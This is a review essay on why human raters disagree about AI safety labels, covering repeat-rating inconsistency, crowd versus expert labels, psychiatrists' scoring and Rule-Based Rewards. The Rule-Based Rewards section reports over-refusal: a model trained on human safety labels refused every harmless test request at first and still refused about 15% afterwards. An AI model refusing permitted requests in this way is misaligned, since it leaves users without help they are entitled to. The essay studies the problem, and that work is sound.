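| Different readings of the question | Yes | Yes, unless raters can ask what it means |
| Different settled values | Yes | Yes |

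More time does little for a rater who has no opinion. Studying a routine greeting for an hour will not give them a view on it. A rater who knows nothing about reactors will not learn how they work by rereading a question about them, but being allowed to look things up would help. The effect of more time is harder to predict when a rater forms a judgement on the spot, because reflection may lead to a settled view or may only show that there are good reasons on both sides.

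Researchers can carry out a modest version of the first experiment by asking each rater twice. Suppose that raters' harm scores for one item have a variance of 600. This total has two parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{stable}} + V_{\text{momentary}}, \qquad V_{\text{momentary}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1 - y_2)^2\big]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the same person's first and second scores. If the average squared difference between them is 400, the momentary part of the 600 is 200 and the stable part is 400. Two thirds of the disagreement then comes from lasting differences between people, such as their values, how they read the question or how they use the scale. A developer with only one score per person can measure the total but cannot separate the two parts.

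Averaging raters' answers evens out the momentary part, which brings the developer closer to what raters usually think. It also merges stable differences in raters' values and in the questions they were answering, and the resulting compromise may match nobody's view.

Researchers rarely ask raters the same question twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, of which only 56 reported whether the same raters gave the same answers at different times. One exception, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), had raters judge how similar two AI responses were, then judge some of the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their answers were highly stable. But similarity is probably easier to judge than harm, so this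 result doesn't show that safety labels are equally stable.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let raters choose more than one label if they felt torn. They chose only one in 83% of responses, which suggests that most of the variation was between people who each had a clear view. Those views may still have been new, however, and a rater who is confident in one label today may be equally confident in a different one next month.

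### A hundred people and 150 prompts

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected unusually detailed data on disagreement about safety. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had an AI model write eleven versions of each, from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). They then used a search algorithm to select 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, covering a wide range of topics. They deliberately favoured borderline cases, and 64% of the selected prompts were at levels 0.4 to 0.6.

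A hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 prompts. For each prompt, they imagined that an AI assistant gave an accurate and helpful response, and scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the top. The raters also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

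Ratings generally rose with the intended harm level (a correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. It could come from a student writing an essay or from a person at risk. Raters had to guess who was asking, decide how much weight to give the worse possibility, and express that judgement as a number.

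All five kinds of answer could produce this pattern. Apart from mistakes, people have little reason to disagree about the weather in Seattle, and the scale limits disagreement at the extremes. If the average score is 97, most raters' scores must be close to it. Developers can therefore use the concentration of disagreement in the middle to see which prompts they should examine, but not why people disagree about them.

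Li and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of information predicted the ratings:

| Information used | Share of the variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27% |
| Rater traits | 2% |
| Rater traits and their interactions with each other | 7% |
| Prompt features, rater traits and their interactions | about 30% |

Prompts about child harm, self-harm or crime received higher scores, while prompts about psychological or social harm received lower ones. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores on average, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Political differences in scores were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

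Personal values could matter more than the 2% suggests. Much of the variance comes from the difference between mild and severe prompts, which no fact about a rater can predict. Traits are also crude stand-ins for opinions, since two women of the same age, education and politics can disagree about the self-harm question. On the other hand, the effects that Li and colleagues cite as evidence of structured disagreement are tiny. Their largest interaction between a trait and a prompt feature had a coefficient of 0.036 standard deviations of the ratings. With 15,000 ratings, even an effect of that size is statistically significant.

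Predicting individuals' scores gives better evidence that raters have lasting views. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a rater's own scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. Something about each person therefore carried over from one set of prompts to the other, and traits had captured little of it. Part of this may be a habit of scoring high or low, because a rater who scores everything 15 points higher than other people is easy to predict without knowing anything about their values.

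All the traits and prompt features together leave about 70% of the variance unexplained. This remainder includes aspects of the prompts that the features missed, stable personal views, momentary judgements and slips. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data cannot separate these sources.

### Raters who score the same thing differently

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored the replies of AI models they were talking to. They used software that represents each prompt as a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each rater, they picked out pairs of prompts whose similarity exceeded 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

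By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM numbers are hard to reconcile. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The figure for the typical rater fits this larger set much better than it fits the 683 pairs. The software compared only the prompts, so a pair could contain two different replies to the same prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and in the others the rater may have liked one reply better.

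The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, reply and AI model were the same. Scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. In the best-known example, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

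| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

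The repeated scores are good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but weaker evidence of why. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could not think of a reason to prefer one score over another. All 18 greetings and other generic exchanges went into that category. The researchers cite the link between content and category as support for their classification, but the content had helped determine the category.

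Slips or differences in the earlier conversation could explain many of the same cases. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as judgements of the whole conversation, so when one rater gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to a thank-you message, the scores might be reasonable if the advice before the first reply had been better. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, which excludes a rater with no opinion who always scores 50.

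A different weakness of the PluriHarms analysis is that its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to a hundred people. In four of these pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. One such pair asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and how to win the trust of teenagers. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, the rater's score was more than 15 points higher for the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful. The paper's later analysis counts those answers as consistent.

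Some of the remainder would appear under almost any conditions. The researchers chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the differences in raters' scores. If differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation. A stricter test set the threshold at two standard deviations of each rater's own differences, which about 5% of differences would exceed if they followed a bell curve. In a wider set of PluriHarms pairs, 15% exceeded it. Large jumps are more common than a bell curve would predict, although this set also includes less similar prompts.

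The clearest results come from the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent:

| What both prompts asked about | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

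For the app, the averages nearly match even though many individual ratings changed a lot, because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Averaging works well there. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed, and one rater gave the two prompts 100 and 0. Phrases such as "ignoring alarms" may sound more alarming than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", or raters may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not. In either case, asking more people would not remove the gap.

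### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes safety labels in one direction. For this they used a different measure. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they calculated

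$$\text{inconsistency ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s scores on as many random prompts}}$$

A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters had average ratios below 1. Those with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, so counting everyone equally makes the labels more lenient.

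But the ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same answer twice. PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on similar subjects, and a good rater should score them differently. If a rater scores five self-harm prompts of increasing severity at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the variance within that theme is high. A rater who gives all five a 90 has zero variance and counts as perfectly consistent, despite giving a question about prevention the same score as a request for instructions.

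This could also produce the link with leniency. Some raters give a high score to any prompt that touches on self-harm, which raises their average and lowers their ratio. Others reserve high scores for the worst prompts in each theme, which has the opposite effect. Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for people who use more of the scale, but not for this difference in approach. In the paper's statistical model, after accounting for rater traits, about half of the remaining variance in the ratio comes from differences between themes and only about a tenth from differences between raters. This also suggests that the ratio depends heavily on which prompts a theme contains.

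A simulation in the paper repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, those with below-median ratios, changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The paper's claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the label for 18.6% of prompts appears to rest on the sum of these two results.

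Some labels will inevitably flip if the remaining raters score 13 points higher and many prompts lie near the threshold. Selecting raters for strictness would have a similar effect. The flipped labels may not be better, and the dataset has no correct answers to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves a reward model. Their result does show that, with five raters per item, the choice of raters can decide the label for a noticeable share of borderline prompts.

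### Inattention and better noise models

One objection to the paper is that the raters were just careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. PluriHarms used fairly light checks. Three items told raters which range of scores to use, and the researchers excluded 8 of 108 participants based on their answers. Someone whose mind wanders on one item in ten would still pass all three at least 73% of the time.

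The Goldman Sachs pair gives a better estimate of how often raters slip. A random score entered by mistake would be more than 30 points from a typical score of 6 about 64% of the time. Only 5% of raters had a gap that large, so slips probably affected about 8% of these pairs, or 4% of individual answers. That rate is too low to explain why 22% to 24% of raters had gaps of more than 30 points on the technical prompts. Raters may slip more often on difficult text, but a more natural explanation is that many of them did not know how dangerous the requests were. It isn't clear whether they had no opinion or formed a weak one from the wording. The paper treats large gaps on equivalent prompts as judgements formed on the spot, though it allows for other interpretations.

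A more technical objection is that statistical models can handle raters' inconsistency. An extended Bradley-Terry model, for example, could give each rater their own error rate and each item its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. Developers should drop or downweight non-attitudes, improve the task when raters form judgements on the spot, fix instructions that people misread, and train on genuine preferences. If a model represents these differences only as amounts of noise, developers can't use it to decide which of these steps to take.

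That reply is convincing. A rater with no opinion and a rater torn between two good reasons may both choose A half the time, and a model fitted only to their choices would then give them the same error rate. The second reply is that inconsistency tends towards leniency, which standard noise models handle badly. This reply is weaker, partly because the leniency may come from how inconsistency was measured, and partly because a model can include a term for each rater's strictness.

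### One dataset, two formats

A rater's answer may also depend on how the developer asks. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 prompts with two replies each from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. Each of 33 computer science students scored single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, compared the two replies side by side and chose A, B or neither. Two students labelled each item, so the researchers could compare different students' answers as well as each student's own answers in the two formats. They turned the separate scores into choices by checking which reply had scored higher.

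| Comparison | Same choice | Opposite choices | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, scoring replies separately | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, comparing replies side by side | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, in the two formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two answers was "neither" or a tie. The students agreed with themselves across the two formats only a little more than they agreed with another person in the same format. Neither format produced clearly better agreement, although developers often prefer side-by-side comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable.

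The students also disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students were at least three points apart on it. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task's design than on the item, and that the formats may measure different things.

The comparison can separate changes within a person from differences between people, which PluriHarms cannot do. However, nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the effect of changing the format is unknown. The change reduced students' consistency only slightly if they would have agreed with themselves 65% of the time on an exact repeat, but a lot if they would have done so 90% of the time. The low overlap is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a slip by either student is enough to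 move an item into or out of the ambiguous set.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) includes the missing comparison for AI raters. It runs each task design three times and measures agreement between the runs before comparing the most common labels across designs. The equivalent for human raters would be a second session in each format.

The instructions may have added to the differences. The researchers asked students to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined, so the same student could think about accuracy when scoring a single reply and about harm when comparing two. Clearer instructions might remove this inconsistency, but adding more raters would not.

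Dsouza and Kovatchev also obtained labels from language models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly by testing which of the two replies was more predictable to each model. The models' labels agreed with one another much more than people's did, with a kappa above 0.8 in most pairings. They differed on almost none of the items that people found ambiguous, with an overlap below 0.07. Replacing people with such models would make the data look more reliable and hide most of the items where people disagree. However, these models are small by 2026 standards, and a reply's predictability doesn't measure its quality or safety.

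### Working out a rater's rules

Repeating items can expose unstable answers, but a rater who consistently misreads the question will pass every such check. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer the rule behind each person's labels instead. They apply their method to the part of DICES in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and it works in four steps:

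1. Researchers draw up a list of concepts that may matter for safety, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "the model changes the subject".
2. An AI model marks which concepts appear in each conversation. It records only what is there, not whether it is harmful.
3. For each rater, a program searches for a short set of rules that reproduces that person's labels. A rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim *and* the model changes the subject". A conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies, and safe otherwise.
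4. The researchers compare these rules with the rules that best reproduce the expert labels.

The researchers first tested the method on AI raters. The rules matched the models' labels on 71% to 83% of new items, depending on the model, dataset and type of rule. In another test, they told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone.

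Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding of the task, because the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful statement, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labelled such replies safe, but the researchers think these raters have a point, because the policy does not say whether deflection is good enough.

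The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers interpret such disagreements as differences in values but do not claim that age causes them.

The method is well suited to separating regular behaviour from random behaviour. Slips follow no rule, and neither do answers from a rater who has no opinion, unless the rater has some habit. The rules a program finds should therefore mostly exclude both, although with only 350 conversations it could find some rules by coincidence. People's labels may be less regular than those of AI raters, so the results from AI raters do not show how serious this problem is for people.

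It is harder to tell whether a rater misread the instructions or holds different values, because both can lead the rater to apply a stable rule. A rater who flags conversations with abusive users may have misunderstood the instructions, or may believe that a safe chatbot should have ended the conversation. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. They also note that misunderstandings and value differences can overlap. Deciding what a vague policy means often requires choosing between values, so a dispute about wording may become a dispute about what counts as harm.

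The researchers avoided asking raters to explain their answers because explanations take time and people often misreport the reasons for their own decisions. A developer could instead change the instructions and collect new labels. If raters stop flagging abusive users once told to "judge only the chatbot's final reply", they had probably misread the task. Raters who keep flagging them despite understanding the new instructions are more likely to be expressing a view about how a chatbot should behave.

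## Experts and written rules as the standard for safety labels

A developer who distrusts the crowd's labels can have specialists label the data instead, or write down what "safe" means and have raters or an AI model apply that definition. These options overlap because specialists often work from a written policy, which they may have written themselves.

### Experts and the crowd in DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected crowd and expert labels for the same 350 conversations. In each, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. The 123 raters were all in the United States. The researchers dropped 19 of them for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104 who had each rated every conversation. An in-house trust and safety expert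 also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

The crowd's majority label disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% the expert said "safe" and the crowd said "unsafe". The researchers had aimed for a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts called about half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority caught only about 40% of those and flagged about 8% of the rest.

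Having too few raters cannot explain the conflicts. If 60% of all such raters would call a conversation unsafe, a panel of 104 would return a "safe" majority only about 2% of the time. Chance would also produce conflicts in both directions, but about 105 conversations went one way and 14 the other. An unusually lenient panel could affect many labels at once, since the same people judged every conversation, but the effect would be small. Even if raters' individual rates of saying "unsafe" had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of 104 raters would have a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

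The crowd was much more lenient than the experts, and the way the researchers combined each rater's answers does not explain this gap either, because it makes the crowd look stricter than it is. Raters answered 16 questions, on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations such as promoting a brand, and a single "yes" counted as a vote for "unsafe". A rater who wrongly says "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, would flag 28% of safe conversations. Raters can also reach a majority for "unsafe" without agreeing on the problem, for example if 20 object to bias, 20 others to misinformation and 20 more to politics.

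One explanation is that the crowd missed harms. Raters spent a median of two minutes on each conversation of up to five turns, including all the questions. An expert may recognise a coded insult or a false medical claim that most people would miss, and a vote will not correct an error that most raters share.

The other explanation is that the experts applied a company policy that the crowd did not share. These experts define the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so their labels partly reflect what the company wants. The check by five experts does not rule this out, because they were verifying an existing label and came from the same team. The conversation topics give this explanation some support, because specialist knowledge rarely settles whether a reply about race, politics or gender is acceptable. About 22% of the conversations were about race, 14% about politics and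 10% about gender, while only about 14% were about medicine or misinformation.

Both explanations are probably true of some conversations, and the reason the experts gave for each label could be used to sort them. Somebody can check whether a claim about a drug was false, but an expert who objected that the chatbot took sides on a controversial topic was enforcing a choice about how a chatbot should behave. Until somebody sorts the 105 conversations this way, treating the 34% as the crowd's error rate assumes that the experts were always right.

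Raters in the crowd also disagreed with others in their own ethnic group. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with each other the most on a measure that corrects for chance. On the simpler measure of how many raters chose their group's most popular answer, White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. These figures do not show which group was stricter, and the groups were small, from 13 multiracial raters to 25 White ones.

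A later project on AI-generated images is more informative about differences in strictness. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate images from 0 to 4 on how harmful they were to the rater and how harmful other people would find them.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
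| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The difference between Black and White raters falls from 0.39 to 0.19 when the question is about other people, and the difference between women and men falls from 0.21 to 0.08. Part of the apparent disagreement between groups therefore depends on whose harm the question is about. Removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images barely changed the pattern, although the researchers had suspected that women gave higher scores because many of the harmful images showed women. A developer who replaces such a crowd with a few experts removes these differences from the data, but the experts may have differences of their own.

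### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, measured how closely three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating AI responses. Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, each psychiatrist scored all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

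The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. The usual threshold for "fair" reliability is 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists raised the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56. The average scores on five of the factors show where the psychiatrists parted ways:

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
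| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

"Boundaries" refers to how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI model and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 92% of responses a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

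In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Rater A first checked whether a response could hurt someone and was satisfied if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and counted a safe but cold response as a failure. Rater C stressed that a model has no information about a user's culture or circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly identified its source as an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies, and that neither averaging the ratings nor training the raters further would resolve it.

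The dispute over boundaries may be easier to resolve than that. On the study's scale, a 2 means "no disclaimer" together with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so Rater C's 2 and Rater A's 4 are both reasonable. If the study had asked separately about the disclaimer and the referral, the raters might have agreed almost perfectly on the facts. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer matters, but the developer would have known that this was the source of the disagreement.

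The paper's discussion also treats high harm scores as more harm and concludes that Rater C saw the most danger. But on the scale in its appendix, 5 means "no foreseeable harm", so by that scale Rater C saw the least. The averages of around 4 to 5 also suggest that few responses struck anyone as dangerous. If nearly all the responses are similarly safe, the ICC will be low even when raters differ only slightly. Much of the disagreement about harm may have been between "very unlikely to hurt" and "no foreseeable harm". That would be less alarming than an ICC of 0.186 sounds, but it would also mean that the study provides little evidence of how well psychiatrists agree on truly dangerous replies.

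Suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed subjects. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points on responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD. The paper's text ranks suicide and self-harm first, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about either. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points. Suicide and self-harm stand out more among the ten most disputed responses, where they account for seven despite making up only a fifth of the dataset.

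Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, since it shows that qualified specialists with the same instructions can disagree this much. Three raters are too few to show how common such disagreement is among psychiatrists. Only one rater held each outlook, so the study also cannot separate a clinical philosophy from a personal scoring habit. The psychiatrists described their reasoning after they had finished rating, and none of them scored the same response twice, so some of the disagreement could reflect momentary variation in their judgements.

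The study also used scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. If Rater C takes two points off every response that lacks a disclaimer, the deduction cancels out when Rater C compares two such responses, but it would matter for a filter that blocks everything below a certain score. The three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries is 3.2, which is close to the scale's description of a response with a partial disclaimer, although none of them was applying that standard.

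### Clinicians who agreed

Other clinicians have agreed with each other much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians judged each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists' scores taken together.

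The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items. For each item, they judged, in effect, whether the chatbot had done a particular thing, while the psychiatrists rated responses on a general scale of severity or empathy. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, which had developed the form. They trained together, and the researchers checked their agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. Any of these differences could explain the higher agreement. Giving the same form to clinicians from outside the company, without the feedback, would show how much the form contributes by itself.

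On a quarter of the judgements, one clinician still disagreed with the other two. The most common conflict between two clinicians was also the most extreme, with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring rule helps to explain this, because a single serious failing puts a whole dimension in the worst category. Two clinicians who agree on everything else can give opposite ratings because one of them thought a crisis number was missing. The single "yes" in DICES likewise turns a disagreement about one detail into a disagreement about safety.

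The agreement does not show that the form rewards the right responses to a suicidal user, but the developers drew on clinical guidelines and outside feedback, which is some reassurance.

### Asking for an opinion or handing out a rulebook

The gap between these two groups of clinicians resembles one that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) produced on purpose in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own views, as a survey does, from prescriptive labelling, which asks raters to set their views aside and apply a standard that somebody else has written.

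To compare the two, they split 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
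| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The third group shows that telling people to apply a standard does not make them agree more if the standard is only a sentence or two long. Those raters disagreed as much as the people who gave their own opinions, and about similar posts. So a developer who asks "which reply is safer?" and adds a one-line definition is probably collecting opinions, even if raters are told to apply the definition.

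The experiment shows that 20 people can learn to apply one view of hate speech, not that the second group's labels were better. They could presumably have learned a different view just as well. Disagreement is part of the result in a survey of opinions, but when raters apply a rulebook, it is a sign that somebody misapplied a rule or that the rules are unclear, and either can be fixed.

Röttger and colleagues warn against data that neither represents people's views nor consistently applies one standard. The comparison of crowd and expert labels in DICES has this problem. The researchers recruited a diverse crowd to capture different views of safety, but the questions came from a list of policy concerns, and the experts who set the reference labels also write policy. Disagreement with the experts is not an error if the crowd was giving opinions, and if the crowd was supposed to apply the policy,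 it needed more detailed guidance.

### Turning a policy into a reward

OpenAI had a similar difficulty when it used human labels to teach models how to handle unsafe requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some raters who ranked replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The instructions left room for personal judgement, and the raters chose what made sense where they lived. Correcting such a mistake, or changing the policy later, often means collecting the labels again.

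Rule-Based Rewards leave most of these labels out. The method has four steps:

1. The developers write a policy that sets out which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond. It should refuse a request for criminal advice briefly, for instance, but decline a request for self-harm methods with an apology that acknowledges the user's distress.
2. They break the policy into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user".
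3. An AI model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given response.
4. A program adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The total is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a judgemental refusal 1.2 and a kind one 0.9. If the probabilities of "criticises the user" are 0.9 and 0.05 and the weight is −2, the totals become −0.6 and 0.8, and the kind refusal wins.

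The program sets the weights using artificial responses whose correct order follows from the policy. For each pair, it applies a penalty of $\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$, which is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher. In the example, the penalty falls from 1.3 to 0. Researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand to check and adjust the AI grader's instructions.

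Mu and colleagues compared three models. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper favors the rules because they score highest on a measure that weights the two columns equally. On that measure, even the model with no safety training beats the one trained on human labels. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably choose the human labels.

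Inconsistent raters only partly explain why the human labels did worse. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test set, which the researchers traced to gaps in the data. Raters had ranked plenty of good refusals of dangerous requests, but only about a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal that raters could rank low. Even if every label was correct, the data contained too few examples of wrong refusals. The figures in the table come from a second attempt, after the researchers had added such examples by hand.

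The raters in this comparison knew OpenAI's policy, had detailed scoring instructions and had labelled similar prompts for months. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training a model to follow the same policy. It gives good evidence that using an AI grader with narrow questions can be cheaper than using raters and lead to fewer needless refusals, but it doesn't test whether the policy is right.

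Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses written text in a similar way, but its principles are broader. An AI model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then compares pairs of answers, and its choices train the reward model for harmlessness. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI model to decide what counts as harmful. A rater with a one-line definition has the same freedom. Narrow rules remove that freedom, but somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

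### What the authors of the rules decide

When labels follow written rules, the people who write the rules make the most important judgements. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and they treat its design as out of scope. Designing the policy is the hardest part for a company that wants to know whether its labels measure safety. A rule to recommend a local crisis service would correct the hotline mistake everywhere, but a rule requiring the US number would lead every grader to enforce the mistake.

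People can read written rules and object to them, whereas nobody can inspect the assumptions of several hundred raters. A clinician in Nairobi, for example, can object to a rule about US hotlines. This only works if the developer publishes the rules and listens to the objections. Röttger and colleagues add that choosing one view risks ignoring minorities who had no part in writing it.

Raters often notice what a set of categories leaves out. In the project on AI-generated images, Wang and colleagues asked raters whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and received 5,372 optional comments. Some raters were frightened by distorted faces or mistook red paint for blood, and neither reaction fits neatly into the three categories. Others distinguished the image from the prompt that produced it, as in "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Raters mentioned fear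 more often than any other emotion, and it came up even for images that they had not marked as harmful.

The comments can't show how widespread these objections are, because commenting was optional. A third of the raters wrote no comments, and 14% wrote more than 20 each. A developer may also have good reasons to exclude some of the objections, since a badly drawn face is arguably a problem of quality, not safety. But a developer who collects only the three labels can't make that choice, because the objections don't appear in the data.

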